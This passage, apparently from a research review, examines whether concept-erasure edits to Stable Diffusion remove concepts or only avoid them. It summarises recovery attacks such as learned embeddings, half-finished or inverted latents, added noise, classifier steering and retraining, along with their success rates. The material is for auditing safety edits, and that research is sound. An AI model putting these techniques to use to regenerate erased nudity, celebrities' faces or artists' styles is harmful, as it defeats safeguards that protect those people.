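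The benchmark also shows that erasing an object can leave its attributes free to affect something else in the image. With "bench" erased, a request for a wooden bench and a bird could produce a wooden bird and no bench, so the erased concept itself had not returned. The attention map for "wooden" had moved from the bench to the bird. Attributes also leaked in about 35% of cases before erasure, so the edits made an existing weakness worse.

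In an unedited model, the attention for "horse" is concentrated where the horse appears. In edited models that still drew the horse, it was scattered over the background, and across the six methods, those with more scatter failed more often. This is only a correlation, but one possible explanation is that the word no longer determines where the horse appears, and something else in the prompt's encoding, such as the end marker, supplies it. Testing that would require deleting the end marker's embedding in the edited model and checking whether the horse disappears.

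### What a partial picture implies

Once a picture has begun to form, the image network may not need any text to continue it. This follows from how it learns. At each step, its noise prediction implies an estimate of the finished latent, which comes from rearranging the formula that mixes a picture with noise in training:

ẑ₀ = (z_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(z_t, t, c)) / √ᾱ_t

Training minimizes squared error, and the estimate with the smallest expected squared error is the mean. A well-trained network's estimate ẑ₀ is therefore close to the average of all the clean pictures that could have produced the latent z_t, weighted by how likely each one is. Early in the run, almost any picture could have produced z_t, so the prompt has a lot of influence over the average. Later, most of the pictures that could have produced z_t may contain a cat.

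Suppose that one unprompted picture in 200 contains a cat, and that the latent contains a blurry shape with two pointed ears. If such a shape is 1,000 times more likely to appear in a picture with a cat than in one without, it raises the odds of a cat from 1:199 to about 5:1. The network's best estimate now includes most of a cat, the scheduler moves the latent toward that estimate, and the next step starts with a clearer shape. Self-attention layers help keep the parts consistent by letting an ear in one place affect what forms where the whiskers would be.

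An edit that changes only the model's response to text does not directly affect this process. Two interventions on ordinary models show that the process occurs: the earlier experiment in which Stable Diffusion finished generating an astronaut after researchers removed the prompt, and Basu and colleagues' causal tracing. The work on Qwen-Image also shows that the object's identity can enter the latent as early as the first block.

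The evidence from edited models is less direct. After redirecting the end marker, Chen and colleagues trained only the layers that process the image, using latents from the first half of the denoising run, when outlines form. The share of pictures flagged fell from 5.1% to 1.3% for user prompts and from 9.8% to 1.3% for adversarial prompts. This fits the idea that a partly formed picture had been carrying the concept. But the training also changed how image positions form their queries to the text, so the experiment doesn't separate the two routes. When those layers were trained without the text edit, 13.9% of the pictures from user prompts were still flagged, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the prompt continuing to supply the concept in later steps.

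The first hint of an object can come from the model's own associations. Li and colleagues noticed that Stable Diffusion often adds glasses when the prompt is just "a man", which they attribute partly to training images of men wearing glasses that the captions don't mention. Similarly, a prompt for a scratching post might produce the beginnings of a cat, which an edited network could then complete. A user can also supply the hint as a starting image or a half-finished latent. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) notes that most evaluations of erasure use only text prompts. *VisualErase* (2026) points out that even methods designed for robustness mostly defend against prompts and embeddings associated with the concept.

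### Why these routes stay open

An erasure method changes how the model responds to inputs the developer has chosen, such as a name, a list of synonyms or the results of a search. The image network's ability to draw the concept isn't limited to those inputs. Foxes and toy animals also have fur, whiskers and pointed ears, so the network probably draws them using much of what it needs for a cat. A developer who wants the model to keep drawing foxes and toy animals can't remove all of it, and any input that combines the right features may still produce a cat. In 2023, *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* concluded that the seven methods it examined were "likely performing input filtering", even though they change the model's weights or its generation process.

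There is some evidence of this overlap. When Saha and colleagues erased "cup", recognition of wine glasses fell from 91% to between 41% and 47%, depending on the method. *RASteer* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the network's internal activity during generation but avoids directions that other concepts need, so it can remove little of a concept that overlaps heavily with them. When the method was used to erase the cartoon dog Snoopy while preserving Mickey Mouse, face-like remnants of Snoopy survived in some pictures. Neither result proves that shared visual features bring a concept back. "Cup" and "wine glass" also have similar text embeddings, which could explain the drop in recognition even if the network draws the two objects without any overlap.

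*Beyond Prompt Attacks* (Zhu, 2026) comes closer to testing the image network itself. Its method pushes the denoising process toward the erased concept, without changing the edited weights or using an adversarial prompt, and finds the smallest total push that makes two image-recognition networks detect the concept. If that push is small, the concept is still easy to bring back.

For nudity, the push was 3.9 after UCE, 75.5 after ESD and 224.5 after RECE. The units have no everyday meaning, but the order fits what each method covers, since RECE redirects inputs beyond the list UCE works from. In fresh samples, which Zhu checked with different detectors, the concept appeared in 16.4% of pictures after UCE, 9.8% after ESD and 1.4% after RECE. Across 18 combinations of concept and method, a larger push generally went with fewer reappearances (rank correlation −0.76). These results suggest that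 editing more of a concept's inputs can also make it harder to reach from within the denoising process, but they don't identify which internal features the push had to activate.

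## Whether erased concepts can still be produced

The tests that made erasure look successful mostly used prompts that named the concept. In 2023 Pham, Marshall and colleagues, who later developed the task-vector method, looked for other inputs that would bring it back. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* covers seven erasure methods for Stable Diffusion, as far as they knew every one published by that September. Without changing the erased models' weights, they found inputs that produced erased concepts for all seven methods.

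### Concept Inversion

Concept Inversion adapts textual inversion, a technique for personalizing a generator. Someone who wants pictures of their own cat supplies a few photographs and makes up a word for the cat. The program then searches for an embedding for that word that helps the image network predict the noise in noisy copies of the photographs, while leaving the network unchanged. After that, the made-up word works in a prompt like any other.

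Pham and colleagues took models from which a developer had erased a concept and searched for an embedding that would still produce it. If some embedding makes a model edited to remove cats draw them, the edit has left at least one way to get them. The test assumes a lot of access: the tester has the weights, example pictures and a fair amount of computing power, and knows which erasure method the developer used. The tester isn't allowed to change the weights, because retraining the model on enough cat pictures would trivially bring cats back.

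For ten everyday objects, an image classifier recognized the object in 77.9% of the original model's pictures. After ESD, prompts with the object's name produced it in 0.2% of pictures, while prompts with the learned embedding produced it in 60.1%. For UCE, the rates were 2.9% and 59.4%. A method called Ablating Concepts had the lowest rate for the name, 0.04%, but the embedding still produced the object in 45.5% of pictures. With Safe Latent Diffusion and negative prompts, the embedding produced the object at about the original rate, as expected, because these methods leave the weights unchanged.

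The averages don't show that recovery sometimes failed completely, or that a method's result on one object is a poor guide to its result on another. After Forget-Me-Not erased churches, the learned embedding produced no recognizable church in 500 pictures, although parachutes erased by the same method came back 93.4% of the time. After Selective Amnesia, which borrows techniques from continual learning, chain saws came back in only 2% of pictures but French horns in 87%.

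For artists' styles, Pham and colleagues asked 50 people how confident they were that a picture had the same style as five real works. Pictures made with learned embeddings scored higher than the original model's imitations. An embedding fitted to an artist's paintings may carry more information about them than the artist's name does, so some of the recovered style may come from those paintings rather than from the model. However, the researchers also found that textual inversion works much worse for concepts missing from a model's training data.

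*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* described its method, ESD, as a way to remove concepts from the weights permanently. After Concept Inversion, developers could no longer support that description by showing that the model rarely produced a concept when prompted with its name.

### Avoidance and removal

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) is the most thorough comparison since then. The team included Gandikota and Bau, who helped develop ESD and UCE, as well as Pham and two others who had worked on Concept Inversion.

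Researchers have proposed two ways an edit could stop a model from drawing cats. Avoidance interferes with guidance, which exaggerates the difference that the prompt makes. The word "cat" no longer steers the picture toward cats, but cat pictures remain about as likely as before when nothing steers the model away from them. Removal makes cat pictures less likely even without a prompt. The word may still steer toward cats, but the model can produce few or no cat pictures, so it produces something similar that is still likely, perhaps a fox.

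An edit that removes a concept should therefore block it whatever the input, but one that works by avoidance should fail when something other than the concept's name guides the model toward it.

The two should also differ in what the model draws in place of the cat. To check, Lu and colleagues generated 25 pictures per concept at increasing strengths of each edit and tracked how far their average CLIP vector moved from the original. With gradient ascent and task vectors, the pictures drifted steadily and often settled on one consistent substitute. With both versions of ESD, they changed more abruptly and then varied widely, much like pictures made without a prompt. This is suggestive at best, because avoidance can also produce a consistent substitute, as UCE does by design when it redirects "cat" to "cushion".

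The main evidence comes from attempts to bring erased concepts back. Lu and colleagues tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with ten objects and three artists' styles, and generated more than 100,000 pictures. Five of the methods were compared earlier. The other two are RECE, which repeats a UCE-style edit on inputs that still produce the concept, and STEREO, which searches for inputs that revive the concept and then retrains the model against them. The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier recognized the erased concept, which was about 78% for the unedited model.

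| Method | Concept's name | Learned embedding | Image begun by the original model | Added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 21.9% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 30.7% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 27.7% |
| Task vectors | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 11.0% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 1.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% |

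### Learned embeddings and text

All seven methods have similar results in the first column but differ in the second. With a learned embedding, the UCE model produced the erased concept nearly as often as the unedited model did. The gradient-ascent model produced it no more often with the embedding than with the concept's name.

Lu and colleagues also ran a search that used the model's weights to choose among real text tokens. It recovered the concept in 26.8% of pictures for UCE and 21.0% for ESD-x, well below the rates for learned embeddings. The gap was widest for RECE, at 7.2% with text tokens and 58.2% with learned embeddings, so testing with text alone would have made RECE look robust.

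Many erasure methods resist the text search but few resist Concept Inversion, probably because a learned embedding can take any value, whereas a text search has to choose from a fixed vocabulary. *SuMa* (2025), which proposes an erasure method of the same name, gives this as the main reason and lists STEREO, DUO and SuMa itself among the few methods that resist Concept Inversion. The claim about SuMa is its developers' assessment of their own work, but Lu and colleagues' figures support the claim about STEREO.

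Gradient ascent shows the opposite pattern, with 6.5% for the text search and 0.6% for the learned embedding. The embedding search is wider but finds less, so it has probably missed inputs that exist. The comparison isn't exact, because the text search adds several tokens and textual inversion learns one new word. So a low rate is an upper limit only on what that search could find.

### Half-finished pictures

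In the completion test, the original model runs the first 10 of 50 steps in generating a picture, and the edited model runs the rest. After step 10, the latent contains rough shapes but little detail. The edited model still receives the prompt with the concept's name, so the edit can counteract the concept during the remaining 40 steps.

With UCE, the concept still appeared in 62.1% of the finished pictures, and in 42.7% when the original model had supplied only five steps. In one example, five steps brought back Van Gogh's style. These results are direct evidence that an edit to the text path leaves the image network able to complete a partly formed picture. The earlier experiments on routes through the latent lacked such evidence from edited models.

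STEREO's rate was only 3.2% with five steps but rose to 21.2% with ten. Its training concentrates on inputs that revive the concept through the prompt, which probably explains why a half-finished image could get around it. Task vectors, which use empty captions during training, had a rate of only 6.1%.

The rate for gradient ascent was 3.2%. This method also damaged the model's general ability to produce images, but the model still produced recognizable images of unrelated concepts about half the time, so general damage can't explain most of the difference.

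This test requires both the original model and the edited one. Anyone who has both can generate a cat with the original, so the test is more useful for auditing an edit than for getting around one.

### Pictures with a hole in them

Testers can also use inpainting, where they hide the central part of an image of the concept and the edited model fills it in. This should make the concept easy to recover, because the rest of the image is intact.

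The classifier recognized the concept in 77.7% of pictures completed by the unedited model and in 61.7% to 69.1% of those completed by the edited ones. Gradient ascent had the lowest rate, 61.7%, though it had almost never let the concept through in the other tests.

But the classifier was given the whole picture, including the part the model hadn't changed. A photograph of a church with a hole in the middle may still show a steeple and a graveyard, so a classifier could label it a church even if the model filled the hole with grass. Interpreting the 61.7% requires knowing how often the classifier recognizes the same photographs with the hole left blank. If that rate were 60%, gradient ascent would have restored almost nothing, whereas if it were 20%, gradient ascent would have restored a lot.

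Lu and colleagues also computed a CLIP score for the filled region alone, which avoids this problem. It was 29.5 for the unedited model, 26.9 for UCE, 25.9 for task vectors, 24.8 for gradient ascent, 23.9 for ESD-u and 22.7 for STEREO. These scores are more informative, but a patch of stone wall may match the word "church" poorly even when it is exactly what belongs there. ESD-u scored lower than gradient ascent, although its erased concepts were much easier to recover on the other tests.

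Individual pictures may be better evidence than either average. After a task vector erased Van Gogh's style, the model could still fill in a recognizable *Starry Night*, even though the method had mostly withstood the learned embedding. The surrounding brushstrokes strongly hint at what to paint, but the model must still have been able to produce it.

### Noise and steering

The added-noise test keeps the ordinary prompt and adds extra random noise to the latent after each denoising step, so it needs neither a search nor a picture. An edit that only diverts the usual denoising path away from cats may not cover nearby paths, and the extra noise may move the latent onto one that still leads to a cat.

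Adding noise brought concepts back in 21.9% of pictures for UCE and 30.7% for ESD-x, even though the prompt was the one these methods had been built to block. Lu and colleagues ran each test several times and kept the picture that best matched the concept. That by itself raises the rates, so they are only roughly comparable with those in the other columns. In some cases, adding noise recovered a church when both the learned embedding and the text search had failed.

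Even samplers that add an ordinary amount of randomness raised the recognition rates for UCE and the two versions of ESD to between 13% and 21%, from close to zero with the standard test's deterministic sampler. Part of these edits' apparent success therefore depended on the choice of sampler.

The preprint of *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* sketches a proof that added noise gives an erased concept a chance of reappearing. The argument assumes that the edited network still has a weak signal for the concept somewhere, which is the point in dispute. It also shows only that the probability is above zero. With random noise at every step, that could mean one picture in a billion, so the measured rates matter more.

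In the final version, Lu and colleagues added a test that steers the latent directly. They trained a small classifier to estimate how likely a noisy latent was to become a picture of the concept, then nudged the latent at each step in the direction that raised that estimate. Zhu's later method works on a similar principle.

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* reports that steering recovered the concept in 45.6% of pictures after erasure with UCE, 47.8% with ESD-x and 33.3% with RECE. For task vectors, steering recovered it in 30.2% of pictures, compared with only about 6% when using a learned embedding or a half-finished picture. Task vectors therefore resist other wordings, but evidently leave much of the model's ability to draw the concept in place.

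Combining steering with added noise had an even stronger effect. The rate rose to 75.6% for UCE, almost the same as for the unedited model, and from 5.8% to 20.3% for STEREO. For gradient ascent it barely changed, from 3.7% to 4.1%. The classifier contributes information about the concept, but its steering could not make the gradient-ascent model generate it.

### Starting from the right noise

With a deterministic sampler and a fixed prompt, the starting latent determines the whole picture. A technique called inversion approximately reverses this process by estimating a starting latent from which the model would generate a given picture.

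Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, used inversion to test whether a model still has plausible starting latents for pictures of a concept after that concept has been erased. They studied nine erasure methods and six concepts, including churches, parachutes and Van Gogh's style, though not in every combination. They had full access to the edited weights. For each picture of the erased concept, they computed a starting latent, ran the edited model forward from it with the picture's caption as the prompt, and compared the result with the original.

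The models reproduced the pictures well with every method. The average PSNR, a measure of pixel error, was about 25 decibels or more, which corresponds to a typical error of roughly 6% of the brightness range or less.

A good reproduction might not mean much if the latent were so contrived that no ordinary run would start from anything like it. Rusanovsky and colleagues therefore measured how likely each latent was. A generator draws its starting latents from a standard normal distribution, for which the negative log-likelihood of a latent z with d numbers is

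−log p(z) = (d/2) · log(2π) + ½ ‖z‖²

More likely latents have a lower negative log-likelihood. Stable Diffusion's latents have 16,384 numbers, and the squared length of a random one is close to 16,384. That gives a negative log-likelihood of about 23,250, and nearly all random latents fall within 300 of it. The single most likely latent is all zeros, but the model produces poor images from it because training never included anything similar. A latent is therefore better judged by how close its value is to 23,250 than by how low it is.

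Ordinary photographs provide the yardstick. Rusanovsky and colleagues inverted a set of pictures without the erased concept and computed

relative distance = D(erased-concept latents, random latents) / D(ordinary-picture latents, random latents)

D is the earth mover's distance between two sets of likelihood values, which is the average amount the values in one set must shift to match the other. Suppose the values for ordinary photographs are 200 away from those of random latents, and the values for churches are 220 away. The relative distance is then 220/200, or 1.1, so by this measure the erased model treats churches almost like ordinary photographs. An edit that made churches very unlikely would give a large number. An illustration in the paper uses 43 for successful forgetting.

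The largest value any method achieved was 2.49, for parachutes after ESD. Many values were close to the unedited model's, and some were below 1. Rusanovsky and colleagues concluded that the models had not forgotten the concepts.

The existence of these latents is well established, but their typical likelihood doesn't mean that a user would come across one by chance. The likelihood formula depends only on the length of the vector z. A vector of ordinary length can still have its 16,384 numbers arranged in a pattern that outlines a church, which random numbers would practically never do. Finding out how often chance produces such a latent requires generating pictures from random latents and counting how many show a church.

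Rusanovsky and colleagues also looked for several latents that lead to the same picture. They chose five pictures for each concept, began the search from unrelated photographs, and found at least ten latents every time, so a developer couldn't fix the problem by blocking a single latent. The latents were 0.58 apart on average for their Van Gogh example and 0.69 for a tench, on a scale where two independent random latents would be about 1 apart. They have much more in common than random latents would, probably because each contains some trace of the picture the researchers computed it from.

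In a test that illustrates this worry, the researchers cut a picture of a church into small squares, shuffled them and inverted the result with a model from which churches had been erased. When they put the squares of the regenerated picture back in order, CLIP still rated it as similar to a church, although the model is very unlikely to have learned a concept of shuffled churches. The measurements did distinguish the two cases, since the intact church had a value of 23,050, well within the range of random latents, and the shuffled one had 23,890, far outside it. The model also regenerated the shuffled picture much less accurately.

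### The same models with different kinds of access

Weng, Liao and colleagues built *M-ErasureBench* to compare prompts, learned embeddings and inverted latents on the same models. They also varied whether the tester had the edited model's weights. Testers with the weights used them to compute the embedding or latent, while testers without them computed it with the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then gave it to the edited model.

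The benchmark tests three erasure methods, ESD, UCE and Receler, on ten everyday categories such as airplanes, cats and ships. Receler adds a small set of trained weights and, like AdvUnlearn, trains against adversarial prompts. An object detector checked each picture for the target object, which it found in 96.1% of the unedited model's pictures.

| Input | Model used to compute it | ESD | UCE | Receler |
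|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept's name | None | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Learned embedding | Edited | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Learned embedding | Original | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Inverted latent, empty prompt | Edited | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
| Inverted latent, empty prompt | Original | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |

The rates for the concept's name are several times higher than those Lu and colleagues found for ESD and UCE. The two teams used different objects and different detectors, so comparisons within the table are safer than comparisons between the papers.

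Receler's adversarial training protected it against adversarial prompts, the kind of input it was meant for. These prompts raised the rate for ESD to 66.7% and for UCE to 36.9%, but Receler's rate stayed at 14.8%. Receler also withstood embeddings learned on the original model. When the tester could use Receler's weights, a learned embedding brought the object back in more than half the pictures, and an inverted latent did so almost every time.

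For UCE, access to the edited weights mattered much less when computing latents than when computing embeddings. Latents computed with the original model worked just as well as those computed with the edited one. UCE changes only how the image network processes text, so the two models probably behave almost identically with an empty prompt. Latents from the original model worked less well on ESD and Receler, so these methods seem to have changed more of what the network does without a prompt.

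Weng and colleagues also varied the prompt that accompanied the latent. With latents computed on the edited models, an empty prompt gave rates above 92%, the word "image" gave more than 70%, and the name of the erased object gave more than 50%. Naming the object made it less likely to appear. This is what one would expect of avoidance, since the name triggers the edit, which has little to act on without it.

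The team proposed a repair, IRECE, which uses attention maps to find the part of the latent where the object is forming and replaces that part with fresh noise. With inverted latents and an empty prompt, it lowered the rate from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD, from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler and from 94.9% to 54.4% for UCE. This supports the idea that the latent itself carried the object. But IRECE runs alongside the model during generation, so anyone who has the weights can leave it out.

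### Method by method

UCE is the clearest case of avoidance, in which the edit steers the model away from a concept without removing it. Supplying an embedding, a half-finished picture or a steered latent often brings erased concepts back, and the edit has little effect when the prompt is empty and the starting latent is suitable. ESD-x, which also edits only the layers that take in text, is nearly as clear a case.

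ESD-u changes the layers that ESD-x leaves alone, and it is harder to reverse. Learned embeddings recovered concepts from it about half as often as from ESD-x. But a recovery rate of around 30% on three different tests is still far too high to count as removal. ESD-u's response to added noise also suggests that much of the edit steers the model away from the concept's name.

RECE and Receler train or edit the model against more inputs. Both resist searches over text, and Receler also resists embeddings taken from the original model. Both fail when the tester can learn an embedding from the edited weights. RECE also fails when the model starts from a half-finished picture, and Receler fails when it starts from an inverted latent. The two methods are better described as making the model avoid a concept on more inputs than as erasing it.

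Task vectors fall in between. They withstand learned embeddings and partly formed pictures, so they don't belong with UCE. But steering recovered the concept in nearly a third of pictures, and the *Starry Night* example shows that at least some of Van Gogh's style survived.

STEREO and gradient ascent resist most of the tests. Models erased with STEREO still produced the concept about a fifth of the time when they were given pictures that the original model had begun, and about as often when steering was combined with noise. With gradient ascent, the concept came back at most 6.5% of the time on every test except inpainting, where the score is hard to interpret. That makes gradient ascent the best candidate for a method that actually removes concepts, but it also damaged many unrelated ones, and STEREO did nearly as much damage.

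Even for gradient ascent, removal of the concept is still a hypothesis. Rusanovsky and colleagues and Weng and colleagues found that every method they tested with inverted latents failed, but neither group tested gradient ascent or STEREO, so the two most resistant methods have not yet been tested this way.

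## Whether recovery shows that the concept was kept

A recovery test may itself introduce the concept it is meant to detect. Concept Inversion learns an embedding from pictures of the erased concept, and people use the same technique to make a generator draw things that were not in its training data, such as their own cat. So when Concept Inversion makes an edited model draw churches, the model may have kept the concept, or the embedding may have supplied it from the pictures.

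Bogen and colleagues describe a similar problem in generative models more broadly. A model can produce something its developer had removed by combining information in a user's prompt with what it has learned about similar cases.

Rusanovsky and colleagues set the question aside by counting a concept as remembered if the model can generate it with reasonable likelihood, whether from its training pictures or by generalizing. That definition suits a developer who only wants to know whether users can get the pictures. But a model never trained on pictures of churches might pass the same test, so passing doesn't show that a concept survived an edit. The distinction affects what developers should try next, because a better edit might remove a concept the model has kept, but even a perfect edit would fail a test that supplies the concept.

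### Kept, rebuilt or supplied

A successful recovery has three possible explanations. The edited model may have kept the weights that draw the concept, so that the test only has to reconnect them. It may rebuild the concept from parts that it needs for other things, such as fur and pointed ears. Or the test may supply the concept, for example through example pictures or a half-finished image. The explanations make different predictions:

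| Explanation | A test that contains no information about the concept | The same test on a model trained without the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Can still bring the concept back | Fails, or takes much more effort |
| Rebuilt from parts | Works if the input happens to combine the right parts | Works about as well, if that model knows the parts |
| Supplied by the test | Fails | Works about as well |

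More than one explanation can be true at once, and tests differ in how much information they give the model. An inverted latent supplies a lot, since researchers compute all 16,384 of its numbers from the picture that the model is supposed to redraw. A learned embedding contains only a few hundred numbers, so the image network has to provide most of the picture. Pham and colleagues found that textual inversion works much worse for concepts missing from the training data, which also suggests that an embedding can't supply everything.

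Lu and colleagues' added-noise test supplies the least information about the erased concept because it adds only random noise, yet it brought some concepts back after UCE and ESD-x. They kept the best of several runs, but choosing among finished pictures can't give a model the ability to draw a church. Those models must already have been able to draw the recovered concepts, either because their weights retained them or because the models could assemble them from parts.

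### Retraining an edited model

Tests that change the weights are harder to interpret. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) used ESD and UCE to erase ten objects and five painters' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then briefly retrained the edited models in two ways. One was DreamBooth, another personalization technique, which changes the network's weights to link a new word to a few example pictures. The other reversed ESD by training the model's predictions toward the concept instead of away from it. They timed the recovery of cassette players, and every run took less than seven minutes on one graphics card.

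A classifier recognized the objects in 74.9% of the original model's pictures. ESD reduced this rate to 0.5%, but it rose to 47.0% with DreamBooth and 76.7% with the reversed training. UCE reduced it to 11.2%, and it rose to 58.3% with DreamBooth and 48.8% with the reversed training. Liu and Zhang concluded that both edits had suppressed the concepts without removing what the models needed to draw them.

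The DreamBooth results are weak evidence that the concept was kept. The original model scored 0.23 on a CLIP-based measure of how well pictures matched Caravaggio's style. ESD lowered the score to 0.10, and DreamBooth then raised it to 0.97. An edit meant to erase Caravaggio doesn't teach a model more about his paintings, so the gain over the original score probably came from DreamBooth's example pictures. DreamBooth could also make a concept harder to produce. UCE had barely erased golf balls, and the classifier still recognized them in 68.5% of pictures, but that rate fell to 15.0% after DreamBooth. The result therefore depends partly on how well a short training run happens to go.

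The reversed training needs no example pictures, but it does need a target. Liu and Zhang build the target from a model's noise predictions for a related concept c\*, such as "building" for "church":

target = ε(z_t, t, c\*) + γ · (ε(z_t, t, c) − ε(z_t, t, ∅))

Here γ sets how strongly the training reinforces the concept c. The paper leaves unclear whether these predictions come from the original model or the edited one. ESD reverses the difference that a word such as "cat" makes to the predictions, so if they come from the edited model, the training would reinforce the reversed difference and push the model further from cats.

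The ESD models recovered their objects at about the original rate, so the training target probably came from the original model. If it did, the training copied the concepts back from a model that had never lost them.

Liu and Zhang didn't retrain a model that had never seen the concepts. If such a model learned to draw churches just as well in seven minutes, their recovery rates would reflect how quickly diffusion models learn and would be little evidence of what the edits had left behind.

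### Learning a style without having seen paintings

For artistic styles, there is a model close to that missing control. Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-In Art*, trained a generator almost entirely on photographs and then taught it to imitate painters. (Three members of the team, including Gandikota, had also helped develop ESD.)

The researchers started with a large collection of photographs and removed any that had captions mentioning art or that CLIP scored as similar to art. That left 9.1 million captioned images. When they checked 10,000 of these by hand, about 0.7% still contained some kind of art, such as a sculpture or a logo, but none contained a painting. They estimate that about a third of the images used to train Stable Diffusion 1.4 contain artwork. For the text encoder, they replaced CLIP with BERT, which was trained only on text, because CLIP might have brought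 in visual knowledge of art.

Ren and colleagues then trained a small set of extra weights for each of 17 artists, using 9 to 50 paintings per artist. They showed people real works by an artist and asked which of two generated pictures matched the style better. People chose the adapted model's picture over one from Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the artist's name 76.2% of the time. The adapted model restyled existing pictures about as well as Stable Diffusion 1.4 did with the same kind of extra weights.

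After training on about 20 paintings, a model previously trained on almost no art and one trained on a great deal of it produced roughly similar results. An edited model could therefore imitate Van Gogh after similar training without having kept his style, which makes the DreamBooth results weak evidence that styles were kept. This objection matters less for Concept Inversion, which leaves the weights unchanged and so supplies much less new information. It may not apply to objects, which Ren and colleagues didn't test.

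Their results also suggest that a test that gives the model less information about the style can distinguish the two kinds of model. StyleAligned transfers a style by sharing attention between pictures, without retraining the model. Its output with Stable Diffusion scored 0.47 for similarity to the artist's real works, compared with only 0.22 with the model trained on photographs. Prior exposure to art therefore made a large difference, which training on examples had mostly hidden.

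Ren and colleagues also estimated which training images had most influenced some of the generated pictures. The top five for a picture in Picasso's style were all paintings from the small set of examples, while the top images for pictures in the styles of Matisse and Lichtenstein were photographs. These estimates are rough, but they are consistent with the model taking part of a style from the examples and building the rest from what it had learned about ordinary scenes.

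### Building a whole from familiar parts

Diffusion models can draw combinations of concepts that were not in their training data. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) gives the example of a chair shaped like an avocado, which a model can draw if it has learned about chairs and avocados separately. *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models* (2022) had already combined a model's predictions for several descriptions to produce complex scenes absent from the training data.

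It is hard to be sure that a combination was absent from a large generator's training images. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* by training small models from scratch on simple computer-generated images. One set of models learned four shapes and eight colors. When the training images covered three quarters of the 32 pairings, the models drew all the missing pairings correctly.

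Variety mattered more than the number of images. With about 15,000 images in every case, accuracy on the missing pairings rose from near 40% when each shape had appeared in two colors on average to 100% when each had appeared in six or more.

The same models did much worse on values outside their training range. Those trained on circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels succeeded up to 24 pixels but failed at 27 and above. Models trained on pictures of two to seven circles drew the right number only 52.5% of the time when asked for zero, one, eight or nine.

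*Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025) investigates why some models can draw more objects than their training images contained while others can't. In the successful models, the prediction at each place depended mainly on nearby pixels and the relevant part of the instruction. Forcing a failing model to work this way made it succeed. What a model can combine therefore depends on how its knowledge is organized as well as on its training data.

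A model is most plausibly rebuilding an erased concept when it can still draw closely related things. A model with "bicycle" erased can still draw motorcycles and wheels, and probably needs few new details to produce a bicycle. Rebuilding a particular person's face is less plausible, because the ability to draw other faces doesn't determine which face belongs to the name. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) suggests that large models may have learned so many parts that much of what seems new to them is a new combination of those parts. If so, many recovered objects could have been rebuilt, but nobody can infer how many from experiments on colored shapes.

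### Retraining on pictures of other things

A recovery test largely avoids the objection that retraining taught the model the concept again if the retraining pictures don't show that concept. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *Unstable Unlearning* because developers often retrain models for ordinary reasons. They erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, retrained the edited model on pictures of other celebrities, and then prompted it with the erased names. They did the same for cars, ships and birds, using pictures of other objects.

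The table shows how often a classifier recognized the erased concepts before and after this retraining. EraseDiff, like ESD, erases a concept by training the weights.

| Erasure method | Celebrities, before | Celebrities, after | Objects, before | Objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 19.2% | 99.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 4.5% | 3.3% |
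| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

Pictures of other people can't teach a model what an erased celebrity looks like, so the models edited with ESD and EraseDiff must have kept the faces and some link to the names. This is the best evidence that erased concepts can survive in the weights. The evidence is slightly weaker for objects, because a ship may have more in common with the retraining pictures, but a return to 99% is hard to explain unless the models had kept most of what they needed to generate the objects.

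After retraining, erased objects sometimes appeared without being requested. For example, a prompt for an airplane could produce a car, even though the retraining pictures didn't show any cars.

The low rates for UCE don't show that it removed the concepts, because learned embeddings recovered objects from UCE models in well over half of pictures in several of the earlier tests. Ordinary retraining probably just leaves UCE's word redirections in place. Suriyakumar and colleagues likewise suspect that UCE resists recovery because it maps each word directly to a more general one and changes only the cross-attention layers. Recovery in this test is therefore strong evidence that the model kept the concept, but a failure to recover it is only weak evidence that the concept was removed.

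Suriyakumar and colleagues also analyze a simplified, linear diffusion model to explain why retraining has this effect. Let C be the set of directions in the weights that represent the erased concept, and let P_C(∇L) be the part of the training gradient that lies in those directions. They prove that

‖P_C(∇L)‖ ≥ 2 · √(1 − α_t) · √γ

where 1 − α_t is the share of noise at step t, and γ measures how far the directions used by the new pictures overlap with C. If there is any overlap, training on the new pictures also changes the weights that used to represent the erased concept.

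The proof assumes that the edit set those weights to zero. A model that never learned the concept could satisfy the same assumption, so the theorem shows how retraining can reach the weights, but not that anything remained in them after the edit. The evidence that something remained comes from the experiments with faces.

### Adding back a signal from the original model

*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests edited models without changing their weights or prompts. Its method, SAE-Audit, finds internal features that respond to a concept in the original model and adds the corresponding activity to the edited one. The method requires access to the weights of both models.

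They began with pairs of prompts that describe the same scene with one word changed, such as "cat" and "dog". At three places in the image network, they trained sparse autoencoders on the original model's activity, then used the same autoencoders to measure the edited model. This allowed them to compare the two models feature by feature. They scored each feature by

V = A · (1 − R)

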